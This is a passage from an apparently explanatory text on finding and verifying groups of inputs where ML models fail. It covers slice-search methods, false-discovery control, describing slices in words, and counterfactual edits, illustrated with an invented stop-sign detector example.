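For slices with three attributes, this search was about 115 times faster than checking every combination and 12 times faster than a tree search without the pruning and joining steps. For slices with four attributes, it was 510 times and 7 times faster, respectively. Chen and colleagues called a slice an error slice if the model's average score on it was more than 0.2 below its overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1. For four models that locate people's joints in pictures, they found 11,357 error slices for the smallest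 model, 5,159 and 2,259 for the next two, and 2,053 for the largest. Many of these slices must overlap, because one picture of someone lying down in black clothes with crossed legs belongs to many combinations. There are too many slices to read through, so in practice a developer starts with the worst.

Each slice comes with a description, so the engineer does not have to guess what a cluster has in common. But the search can only find weaknesses that the attributes cover, so it cannot identify snow as a problem if no attribute describes the weather. The tags may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags rarely change a slice's average. This is reasonable for random mistakes in large slices, but it would not hold if the tagging model missed snow in the same dark pictures in which the detector misses the sign.

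### Finding patterns of words

In text, words can serve as tags, but there are thousands of them. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues tried Slice Finder for *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2022), and it did not complete any run within 12 hours. Their own program, PREMISE, searches for a small set of word combinations that are more common in the model's errors than in its correct predictions, or the reverse.

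In their example, a model that answers questions about pictures gets "How many ducks are in the picture?" and "How many roosters are in the puddle?" wrong, but answers "Do you see ducks in the puddle?" correctly. The pattern "how, many" points to a problem with counting. "Ducks" is also frequent, but it appears in both errors and successes.

PREMISE chooses patterns by the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Imagine sending someone a list of the questions that contain "how many". If *k* of *n* questions contain it, there are C(n, k) possible lists, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Picking out the right list takes

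log₂ C(n, k) bits

If the receiver already knows which questions the model got wrong, the sender can describe the errors and the successes separately:

log₂ C(n_wrong, k_wrong) + log₂ C(n_right, k_right) bits

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and "how many" appears in 100 questions, 90 of them wrong. A single list of the questions containing the phrase takes about 464 bits, while separate lists for the errors and the successes take about 269 in total, a saving of 195. If the phrase were spread evenly, with 20 uses among the errors and 80 among the successes, the saving would be only about 3 bits. Describing the pattern also takes roughly 11 bits per word with a vocabulary of 2,429 words, or about 22 bits for "how many". That is far less than the 195 bits saved when the phrase is tied to the errors, but more than the 3 saved when it is spread evenly.

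The full method minimises L(M) + L(D | M), the length of the pattern set M plus the length of the data D given those patterns. PREMISE starts from single words. In each round it tries adding a word or a pair, extending a pattern or merging two patterns, and keeps the change that saves the most bits. Each candidate must also pass a statistical test for whether its frequency differs between errors and successes. The search stops when no change shortens the total length. A pattern can include alternatives, such as "what" with any of "color", "colors" or "colour".

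This scoring keeps the list short because it judges the patterns as a set. Once the set includes "how, many", adding "how, many, are" saves little more. On 28,032 questions given to a system that answers questions about pictures, PREMISE returned 29 patterns for errors and 26 for successes. A decision tree produced 4,309 patterns, and a method that looks for individually significant patterns returned 575. On a second system, PREMISE found 41 error patterns, while the tree method produced 3,371 patterns in all. For a program that finds names in text, Anchors, which explains one prediction at a time, gave about 4,100 patterns, compared with 190 from PREMISE.

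The patterns for successes were also useful. One, which combined "clock" and "time", revealed false successes. The system often got questions that matched this pattern "right" because the expected answer was a placeholder for words outside its vocabulary.

A simpler alternative for text is to train a second classifier to predict the first one's mistakes from readable features. Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021) did this in *Accountable Error Characterization* for a model trained on film reviews and tested on tweets about airlines. The model classified only 60% of the tweets correctly. The features included question words, emotional words and mentions of times or organisations. Of the 50 test tweets that the second classifier ranked as most likely to be errors, 76% were errors, barely more than the 74% found by picking the tweets on which the first model's confidence was lowest. The advantage of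 the second classifier is that its features suggest where to look, although a ranking of features does not define a group of errors.

### Groups that words don't mark

Some language model failures are related in meaning but share few words. In one test, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. It also wrongly said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both mistakes may come from treating cold places as northern, but a list of shared words would not reveal that.

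These examples come from *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that needs only a small number of human judgements. The algorithm starts with a few examples that a person has labelled as inside or outside the slice, and trains a classifier to recognise the slice from a language model's internal representations. It then picks another example for the person to label, usually one whose classification is uncertain. The algorithm adds the newly labelled example to the training set and repeats the cycle until the labelling budget runs out.

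They tested this on online comments, using internal representations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For a slice called "disagree", a neural network recognised members with 85.8% accuracy after training on 250 of 12,504 labels, or 2%. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels, about 8%. Slices about identity, such as "female" and "christian", needed only a few hundred labels, but in some setups recognition of "disagree" and "sad" hardly improved over the first 1,000. People had defined all of these slices beforehand, so the experiment shows that a few labels can be enough to recognise a known group, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. It doesn't show that a model makes more errors on that group.

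The best method depends mostly on whether the relevant features already have names. Direct enumeration is the natural choice for tables. Tag-based methods suit everyday photographs that a general model can describe reliably. Clustering is better for data that such a model can't describe well, or for problems that nobody thought to list, but it needs a suitable embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own embeddings for brain-wave recordings and for some of their tests on X-rays. Word patterns suit short texts whose wording reveals the problem. If it doesn't, embeddings and a few human labels will probably work better.

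### Slices that look bad by luck

All of these searches compare many groups and report the worst, so luck will produce some of the results. Take random groups of 20 pictures from a set with an error rate of 8%. On average a group contains 1.6 errors. The probability of five or more is

1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(20, k) · 0.08ᵏ · 0.92²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.018

Among 1,000 such groups, about 18 will have an error rate of at least 25%, three times the average, even though their members have nothing in common. Chung and colleagues calculate that even eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one.

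HiBug2's thresholds allow some slices to qualify by chance. With a classifier that is right 78% of the time, a slice of ten pictures counts as an error slice if five or more are wrong, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe limits on size and score but no correction for the number of slices they examine. They found that the worst slices for four object detectors overlapped by 86% on average. This suggests that the detectors struggle with the same pictures, but it doesn't rule out a chance effect of which pictures were in the test set, because all four detectors were tested on the same ones.

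A higher minimum group size helps, since chance has less effect on larger groups. *FreaAI* (2021) warns that small slices are more likely to be artefacts of overfitting. However, a size limit can't remove every group that arises by chance, and a strict one will hide real weaknesses in rare conditions.

*False-discovery control* limits the expected share of reported slices that are accidents. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, starts with a p-value for each slice, the probability of a result at least this bad if the model did no worse there than elsewhere. The user sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and chooses a tolerable share *q* of false discoveries. The procedure then finds the largest *k* for which

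k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k ÷ m) · q

and reports the first *k* slices. With 1,000 slices and *q* = 10%, a slice with five errors in 20 has a p-value of 0.018. It would pass only if at least 184 slices had p-values that low, and luck supplies about 18. A slice of 200 pictures with 40 errors has a p-value below one in a million, so it passes easily.

Slice Finder uses a version called alpha-investing, which suits a search that tests slices one after another. It starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. Overlapping slices complicate both procedures because the tests on them are not independent.

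A correction also needs valid p-values. If people or a tagging program defined the slices without looking at the model's errors, the p-values are valid as long as the correction counts every slice tested. But Domino and Spotlight use the errors to cluster pictures, so an ordinary p-value calculated on the same pictures means very little. A simple check is to shuffle the "correct" and "wrong" marks among the pictures and rerun the whole search. Any slices found this way are due to chance, and they show how bad a chance slice can look. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses a related idea to audit language models. It compares real descriptions of errors with manufactured decoys, but gives no formal guarantee on the share of false discoveries. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests whether any sufficiently common subgroup falls below a required level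 of performance, even if the auditor chooses where to look next as the results come in.

The most dependable check is again sample splitting. The engineer fits the rule that defines the slice on discovery data, freezes it, and then audits it independently, as *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) sets out. If the engineer froze the 18 accidental groups and drew 20 new pictures for each, about 0.3 groups (18 × 0.018) would be expected to have five or more errors again. The new sample has to be large enough, because with only 20 pictures, a real slice with an error rate of 25% would have fewer than five errors, and so fail this test, 41% of the time.

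The 1,000 stop-sign pictures originally meant for reading by hand contain only about 80 real misses, too few for a good search. The engineer instead gives the algorithm half of the cleaned set, 4,900 pictures with about 400 misses, and leaves the other half untouched. A clustering method returns a group of 50 pictures. The detector missed the stop sign in 45 of them, and most of the 50 show snow.

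The algorithm selected these pictures partly because the detector had missed the signs in them, so they don't show that the detector misses 90% of signs in snow. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. A search that returned only the misclassified 10% would make the model's accuracy on such images look like zero.

The engineer therefore has to apply the group's definition to the untouched half and count the successes as well as the misses. The fitted mixture model can't do this unchanged, because it uses the detector's predictions to assign pictures to clusters and would again favour misses, so the rule for membership has to depend on the picture alone. "Snow" is an obvious candidate, but some of the 50 pictures show no snow, and the engineer has not yet checked what else they have in common.

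## Describing a group in words and checking the description

The 50 pictures are of little use to the company until someone describes what they have in common. From a description such as "the detector misses stop signs in snow," a team can decide which pictures to collect or where to delay a launch. But that claim covers every snowy picture, including those the algorithm left out of the group, so it can be false even if it fits all 50. All 50 signs might also be on metal poles, for example, but that wouldn't show that the detector misses signs on metal poles in general.

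Most researchers who built slice discovery tools judged them by whether the images in a slice seemed to have something in common. They rarely checked whether a user who described that common feature in words would be right about where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*

### How often people describe a slice correctly

They trained a small image network, ResNet-18, to recognise objects in everyday photographs, and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, and made four groups of randomly chosen misses as a baseline, for a total of 60 slices. Fifteen students with some training in machine learning looked at 12 slices each, without knowing which method had produced them. For every slice, a student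 saw 20 pictures, wrote one description that fitted as many of them as possible, and ticked the pictures it fitted. Three students described each slice, so the study collected 180 hypotheses.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers looked for pictures that matched its wording and calculated the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on all pictures of the object − accuracy on the pictures that match the description

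They estimated both accuracies from samples, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They needed at least 15 matching pictures for a test and found them for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. Of these, 51% were correct.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Standard error (points) | Pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |
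| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The students' descriptions of PlaneSpot's slices were about as likely to be wrong as right, although the slices looked just as coherent as Domino's and the students found them about as easy to describe.

How well a description fitted the slice did not predict whether it was correct. Across the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the correlation between the number of matching pictures and correctness was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two tools. This comparison included fewer than 90 hypotheses, so it could have missed a weak link but would probably have shown a strong one.

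The students also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two tools, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. Different descriptions of a slice can both be true, so a team could test each one, but a single reader can't safely assume that a slice's meaning is obvious.

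The percentages are less reliable than the comparison between methods. With 15 to 40 matching pictures per hypothesis, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 8 to 13 points, so a 20-point threshold will wrongly accept some hypotheses and wrongly reject others. Two alternative ways of finding and comparing pictures changed the share of correct hypotheses from 51% to 37% and 68%, though Domino came first and random errors last every time. The study also covers only students, one dataset and one small model that made many mistakes. Doctors looking at slices of X-rays might do better because they know what to look for, or they might disagree in other ways.

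Later user studies do little to settle this. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with its predecessor. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, but nobody tested whether the descriptions were true. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) worked with a single researcher in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*

### Why a slice looks worse than the group it stands for

A description can fit nearly every picture in a slice and still be wrong, because the search favours the pictures in a group that the model fails on. The slice therefore exaggerates the group's error rate, as the zebra example showed. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this *selection effect* explains why coherent slices misled their students.

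Suppose all 50 pictures in the stop-sign slice show snow. The half of the data that the algorithm searched might contain 250 snowy pictures, of which the detector missed 45, or 18%. If the algorithm groups the 45 misses with only five of the 205 successes, it returns a group with a miss rate of 90%. Domino tends to form such groups because it gives heavy weight to shared outcomes.

In the invented example, the engineer draws 200 snowy pictures from the untouched half, and the detector misses 36 of them, or 18%, compared with about 8% overall. The weakness is real, but far smaller than it appeared in the slice.

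By the 20-point rule, the snow hypothesis would count as incorrect because the gap is only 10 points. That rule suits a model that misses about a quarter of all aeroplanes or trains. But a detector with an 8% miss rate would have to miss more than 28% of snowy signs for the hypothesis to count as correct, and a car maker would surely want to know if the miss rate even doubled in snow. The company should choose its threshold before it sees the result, based on how serious a miss would be.

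The fall from 90% to 18% could also mean that the 45 misses share something more specific than snow, such as snow stuck to the face of the sign, that most of the 205 successes lack. In that case the description is too broad, and a more specific one would show a larger gap.

### Letting a model write the sentence

Reading slices is slow, so many tools use another model to describe them. These descriptions often read well but can still be wrong. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested descriptions that Domino produced for ImageNet errors in six categories, including bananas, brooms and lemons. Some descriptions were filled-in templates and others were generated captions. About 62% of the template descriptions and 33% of the captions either made no sense ("a photo of setup by banana") or didn't mention the object. One description of a group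 of lemon errors was about three oranges and an apple.

They removed these and measured how often two classifiers failed on new web pictures that matched the remaining descriptions. They did the same for descriptions that people had developed with AdaVision, the researchers' own tool.

| Pictures tested | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 (a strong classifier) | Failure rate, ResNet-50 (a weaker one) |
|---|---|---|
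| Matching AdaVision descriptions | 28.5% | 56.9% |
| Matching Domino's template descriptions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Matching Domino's captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Web pictures found by the object's name alone | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation pictures | 11.5% | 23.7% |

The automatic descriptions led to pictures about as hard as ordinary ImageNet ones. These were harder than web pictures found by name alone, which suggests that some of the descriptions captured something that makes pictures hard. But that comparison favors the descriptions, because a search for "a photo of a broom" tends to return a clear view of a broom and little else.

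One caption, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", is fluent and describes a coherent set of pictures, but the strong classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it. Gao and colleagues point out that a caption can describe a group of failures without including their cause. A captioning model describes what is in the picture and has no information about which part of the scene caused the classifier to fail.

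In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues measured separately how well a sentence describes a cluster and whether it points to a failure. They clustered the pictures that a model found hard and selected sentences for each cluster from a large prepared list. The *coverage* of a sentence is the share of pictures in the cluster for which it is true. A sentence points to a failure if the model does worse by a set margin on all the pictures the sentence fits, inside and outside the cluster. On one set of street scenes, the sentences closest to each cluster covered 72% of its pictures on average, but only 2% of those sentences pointed to a failure. A sentence can have high coverage without pointing to a failure if it describes something common in street scenes, such as a road, that is present whether or not the model does well.

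To address this, they compared each hard group with the most similar easy group and discarded the sentences that fitted both. On the same street scenes, this raised the share of sentences that pointed to a failure from 2% to 38%, but coverage fell to 28%. The comparison helped on one of two other sets of street scenes, but made results worse on the other and on ImageNet.

The algorithm may also form a cluster that has no common feature to describe, and a captioning model will produce a sentence for it anyway. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) looked at photographs of faces and birds for which people had already recorded the attributes. Two pictures with many attributes in common could be far apart in the network's embedding, and close neighbours sometimes shared none. The describing model can also add its own errors. *CB-SLICE* warns that its explanations have no connection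 to how the tested model reached its answers, and may carry over the describing model's biases.

PRIME avoids clustering by tagging the pictures first, as HiBug2 does, and it has a useful rule against superfluous detail. If a description has two tags, removing either one must leave a group on which accuracy is at least 10 points higher. If it has three, removing any one must raise accuracy by at least 5 points. One classifier recognised 86% of apes overall but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch", and it did better on apes with only one or two of those tags. The rule would remove "woman" and "chair" from the broom caption if brooms were just as hard to recognise without them. Rezaei and colleagues also checked their descriptions on pictures not used in the search and found similar drops in accuracy.

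### Proposing many sentences and testing them

Another approach treats the describing model as a source of guesses. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, give a language model captions for 20 pictures from each of two sets and ask how the sets differ. They repeat this with other samples to collect more suggestions. CLIP then compares every picture in both sets with each suggestion, and the program ranks the suggestions by how well they separate the sets. In its simplest form the score is

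average match in set A − average match in set B

This second step is necessary because a difference between two samples of 20 may not hold for the full sets. Dunlap and colleagues tested the method on pairs of sets with known differences. The hardest pairs had subtle differences, such as people doing yoga in the mountains versus people meditating there. On these pairs, the top suggestion scored 61% of the available marks and the best of the top five scored 80%, with half marks for a partial match.

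If set A is a slice and set B is everything else, a high score shows only that the sentence describes the slice. If A instead contains all the errors and B all the successes, the formula for error coverage given earlier implies that a sentence that is true more often in A must describe a group with an above-average error rate. The engineer should therefore compare all the errors with all the successes, using data that the search has not used.

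Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built this precaution into a similar system for text. They split each collection in half. A language model receives samples from one half of each, with a statement of what the user wants to know, and proposes 60 hypotheses. A second model discards those that fail a statistical test on the same halves. Crowd workers then judge how well the remaining hypotheses describe texts sampled from the other halves. Zhong and colleagues report that many of the 60 are no more often true of one collection than of the other. Their 675 test problems include comparing the inputs a language model gets right with those it gets wrong. They warn that the system finds correlations and can't identify causes.

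AdaVision relies partly on people to guess which descriptions fit a model's failures. A user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The tool runs the tested model on them, and the user marks a few results as passes, failures or off-topic. The next search looks for pictures that resemble both the description and the failures, so the user can spot a pattern and reword the description. A language model also suggests descriptions to try. In a 40-person study, participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with a plain search. Some who tested Google's commercial object detector found that it missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

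AdaVision has a selection effect of its own. Each round steers the search toward pictures like the earlier failures, so a user can't estimate an error rate from the pictures they collect. The rates in the table above come from new searches that used only the final wording and left out pictures the user had already seen. However, the researchers tested only the five AdaVision descriptions per category that had produced the most failures, and one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six categories.

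*GH-ESD*, from a team at Apple, starts with hypotheses and ties them to particular objects in a picture. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists conditions that are likely to cause trouble, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, then captions marked regions in a sample of the data, and the language model turns recurring features into more hypotheses. Finally, the vision-language model looks at each marked object and decides whether the hypothesis is true of it. The match score is

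e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

where "yes" and "no" stand for the model's raw scores for those two answers. If "yes" scores 2 higher than "no", the match score is 0.88. A hypothesis survives if, among objects with a match score above 0.5, the tested model's errors become more frequent as the score rises.

Marking the object matters because a photograph may contain ten faces, only one of them behind a post. A whole-picture method can't show whether the error involved the hidden face. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the ten top-ranked results were correct when the method evaluated each face separately, compared with six when it evaluated whole pictures.

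The Apple team built a benchmark of real detection errors. Three researchers defined its 21 error slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours on the labelling. *GH-ESD* produced 102 hypotheses. An AI judge rated 74% of them relevant to a known slice, and together they covered 90% of the known slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which the judge rated 36% relevant, and they covered 71% of the known slices. Sentences have an advantage over tags because they can express relationships. "Bicycle partially occluded by a person" specifies which object is hidden, while the tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" do not.

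Two features of the evaluation may have inflated the method's results. The judge was the same language model that *GH-ESD* used to write its hypotheses. The team also replaced every prediction outside the 21 slices with the correct answer, which removed the stray errors that produce false slices in real data. The trend test takes the steepest slope from many small windows of data, so chance can have some effect on the result, although a more conventional correlation test with false-discovery control performed about as well.

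The method also rejected some plausible hypotheses. It dropped "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and "cars occluded severely by trees" because there were too few examples to judge. A reader who saw only the descriptions would probably have believed both.

### Checking a description

The engineer can check a description in the same way whether a person or a program wrote it, starting with the wording. "In snow" could mean snow on the sign, snow on the ground or falling snow. Johnson and colleagues give "far away from the camera" as another description that people would apply differently. They suggest a more formal language for hypotheses, and Errudite, one of the error analysis tools covered earlier, is a step towards one. In their own study they wrote a labelling guide. For "people feeding a giraffe", a picture had to show at least one person, with either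 the person holding food or the giraffe having food in its mouth. A person standing next to a giraffe did not count.

Such definitions measurably improve agreement. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied a category of reasoning failure in which a language model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. An AI judge and human reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were right (a kappa of 0.93) but hardly at all on whether a failure belonged to the category (0.09). Two sets of human reviewers, who had a plain definition and an example, reached 0.66 with each other. When Beesetty gave the same AI judge the reviewers' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second set rose from 0.15 to 0.64. The category was usable, but the judge had been applying a broader definition.

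Checking a description sometimes shows that the user meant something else. A researcher who worked with Yang and colleagues asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained "he" or "she". The researcher wanted texts about power imbalance between men and women, so the second search used those words.

The stop-sign engineer settles on the description "snow is visible anywhere in the picture, on the ground, in the air or on an object". Two colleagues apply it separately to 100 pictures to see whether they agree.

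Next, someone has to find matching pictures without seeing the detector's output. A person who knows which signs the detector missed may be quicker to see snow in those pictures. For the same reason, Johnson and colleagues hid the model's results from themselves while labelling.

An automatic search may return an unrepresentative sample. The students' model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 pictures that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli pictures. Comparing highly ranked pictures for each hypothesis with all pictures of the object could therefore have hidden real weaknesses, so the researchers used CLIP to choose both samples in their main analysis. A search for pictures closer to the hypothesis than to the plain object name found more true matches, but also harder ones. In a small trial, the model was right on 30% of those matches, compared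 with 47% of the matches from the ordinary search.

The stop-sign set is small enough to avoid the problem. Colleagues go through the 4,900 untouched pictures in random order until they have found 200 with snow. At three seconds a picture, even the whole set would take about four hours.

In large collections of text, a language model can pick out the texts that fit a description. SemSlicer, a tool from Yang and colleagues, turns a phrase into a yes-or-no question, adds a few worked examples and asks a model the question about every text. Keyword searches miss too much. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the comments about location, and a carefully built list of related words found 65%. SemSlicer's best automatic version averaged only 72% on F1, a measure that combines the share of selected texts that belong to the group with the share of the group's texts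 that are selected. Even so, SemSlicer identified all seven test groups, out of 26, on which the models really did worse, and wrongly flagged only one other. Random sorting mistakes mostly shrink the measured performance gap, so a large gap can still be detected. Sorting 6,000 comments for one group cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers.

Once the pictures are in hand, the engineer confirms that each contains a stop sign, runs the detector and calculates the gap. It is the 18% miss rate in snow minus the 8% overall, or 10 points. Its standard error is approximately

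√(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 4,900) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus about twice that, so the true gap is probably between 5 and 15 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 snowy pictures. With only 20 of them and the same miss rate, the standard error would be 8.6 points and the interval would include zero.

The last step is to look for counterexamples. People tend to look for cases that support their beliefs, and most tools help them do so by retrieving more pictures like the ones that suggested the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues propose that tools instead show examples that contradict it. For the engineer, these are the 164 snowy signs that the detector found. If snow covers the face of the sign in most of the 36 misses but in few of the 164 successes, "snow on the sign's face" is a better description than "snow". The engineer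 should also look at signs without snow against similar backgrounds, such as pale sand or a white wall. If the detector misses those just as often, the description should be about bright backgrounds.

Either change would create a new hypothesis based on the same pictures used to test the old one, so the engineer would need new pictures to check it.

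## Testing a suspected cause by changing the input

The detector misses 18% of stop signs in snowy pictures and 8% overall, and the engineer confirmed this on pictures the search had not used. The gap is still only a correlation. Snowy pictures are often darker, and in some, snow has stuck to the sign. If one of those differences makes the detector fail, snow in the background may be harmless, and adding snowy landscapes to the training data would waste time.

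This problem is called *confounding*, which means that the suspected factor tends to occur together with another factor that affects the result. A partial remedy is to compare pictures that share one factor but differ in the other. Suppose snow covers part of the sign in 60 of the engineer's 200 snowy pictures, and the detector missed the sign in 24 of those (40%). It missed only 12 of the other 140 (8.6%), which is close to its usual rate, so cover now looks like the cause. But snow-covered signs may also be more common in pictures taken during snowstorms, when falling snow blurs the view. Splitting the data can only remove a confounder that someone has thought of.

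Changing the factor directly avoids the need to list every confounder. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use the standard definition of a causal effect:

average effect = average of (output with the factor − output without it)

The two versions of each case must be identical in every other respect. Comparing two groups that merely happen to differ in the factor estimates something else, and no amount of extra data will fix that. For a single failure, this comparison is the counterfactual test: if correcting the suspected feature alone removes the failure, that feature is a root cause. (The feature can be outside the input too. Researchers also alter concepts inside a network, or replay an agent's run with one step changed.)

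### A test on 400 pictures

In the invented example, the engineer picks 400 new pictures without snow in which the whole sign is visible. The detector misses the sign in 32 of them. An image editor then makes two copies of each picture, each with one factor changed. One copy has snow added to the background, and the other has snow added over part of the sign.

The label has to stay valid after the change. If the added snow hid the whole sign, nobody could recognise it and a miss would not be an error. A colleague who hasn't seen the detector's output therefore checks that the sign is still recognisable in every copy.

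The engineer also makes a third copy of each image with a *sham edit*, in which the editor repaints the same areas without changing what they show. If the detector does worse on these copies than on the unedited images, the editing itself causes some of the drop in performance.

| Version of the 400 pictures | Missed | Found before, now missed | Missed before, now found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 32 | | |
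| Sham edit | 33 | 3 | 2 |
| Snow added to the background | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| Snow over part of the sign | 120 | 90 | 2 |

The engineer compares each picture with its own original, which makes the result much more precise. Background snow raises the miss rate by (6 − 2) ÷ 400, or 1 percentage point, with a standard error of

√(6 + 2 − 4² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.7 points

With two separate sets of 400 pictures, the standard error would have been about 2 points. The effect of background snow is therefore probably below 2.5 points, far too small to explain the 10-point gap. Covering part of the sign raises the miss rate by 22 points, plus or minus about 4.

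The detector may miss signs covered by anything, not just snow. To test this, the engineer could add a brown patch of the same shape, as if leaves were in the way. If the detector missed those signs just as often, the problem would be covered signs in general, and snowy pictures alone might not solve it.

### Rewriting text

Text is easier to edit because a program can replace one word and leave the rest unchanged. Errudite, the error analysis tool from Wu and colleagues, makes such edits to test explanations of errors. They demonstrated it on the reading dataset that Rondeau and Hazen studied, using BiDAF, a network that answers a question by picking out words from a passage.

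When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF answered John Debney, who had arranged the music in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. The error may have occurred because another person's name was present, and four of the ten experts in Wu and colleagues' user study suggested an explanation of this kind.

To check it, a user first defines the group with a query. Errudite's query language has names for the parts of a case, such as the question, the passage and the prediction. It also has functions that extract properties, such as a text's length or whether a phrase names a person, and operators to combine them. The query for "distracted" requires that

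- the right answer is an entity, such as a person, a date or a number
- the passage contains other entities of the same type
- the model's answer is of that type
- the answer is wrong.

This matches 192 cases, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors. The user can then drop conditions to include questions that BiDAF answered correctly. BiDAF gives exactly the right answer to 80% of questions whose answer is an entity, and to 79% when the passage also contains another entity of the same type, so these possible distractors barely affect its accuracy.

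The next step is to apply a rewriting rule, which works like search and replace but can also refer to grammar and to the model's output. For example, one rule changes "who" to "what person" when a verb follows. For the 192 cases, another rule replaced the model's wrong answer in the passage with "#". BiDAF then answered 91 questions correctly. In 56 cases it chose a different wrong answer, nearly always another entity of the same type, and in 45 it chose the same stretch of text with the "#" in it.

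So distractors do little harm overall, yet removing one corrected nearly half of these errors. The two findings are compatible because the first covers all questions with a possible distractor, while the second covers only those that BiDAF got wrong. The second finding needs some caution because all 192 answers were wrong to begin with, so any change could only help, and because the rule deleted the words the model had chosen. Replacing some other name in the passage with "#" would be a fair control.

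In the user study, ten people who had built similar systems each spent 90 minutes with Errudite. Wu and colleagues first asked them to recreate error groups from a published analysis. For "imprecise answer boundaries", participants rated the accuracy of their own versions 4.8 out of 5 on average, but their groups covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors. One person had allowed answers to be off by up to two words at each end, while another had required a high overlap with the right answer. Participants then explored freely, and everyone reported at least one finding. They rated the usefulness of the query language 4.8 and the rewriting rules 3.6, and a few worried about side effects of the edits. The participants' own ratings don't show that their findings were correct.

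Side effects are a bigger problem when a language model rewrites the input. Reber and colleagues study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They ask a language model to reverse one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, and change nothing else. But it also tends to correct typos, so the difference in score between the original and the rewrite partly reflects better spelling.

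Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite each text twice. A positive text becomes negative and then positive again, and they compare the two rewrites, so unwanted changes such as corrected spelling appear in both. They prove that this gives the right average effect under two assumptions, that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption would fail if, for example, the rewriter lengthened texts when making them more helpful but didn't shorten them when making them less helpful.

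### Editing and generating pictures

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to photographs. One model captions a picture, and a language model changes one element of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. An image generator then edits the picture to match. In one case, a classifier recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed to recognise it when the dogs were changed to schnauzers.

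Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 15 ImageNet categories. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 79.9% on the original pictures to 74.0% on the edited ones. As a control, they had the generator reconstruct each picture from its unchanged caption, and accuracy stayed at 79.9%. This rules out reconstruction alone as the cause of the drop, but some unintended changes appear only when the generator makes a real edit. For example, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender.

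Edits can also make the label wrong. One picture labelled "space bar" showed a typewriter, and the edit turned it into a stapler, which has no space bar. Raters found the original label still plausible for 95% of the edited pictures they saw. Prabhu and colleagues consider such failures too rare to matter much, but the accuracy drop they measured was only 5.9 points. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the classifier would otherwise have got its usual 80% of those pictures right, wrong labels could account for up to 4 of those points.

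Generating pictures from scratch is riskier, because there is no original to compare them with. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of "a plate in the grass". Nearly all the generated plates were empty, while plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. An ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the generated plates, which seemed to show a severe weakness on grass but could have been due at least partly to the missing food.

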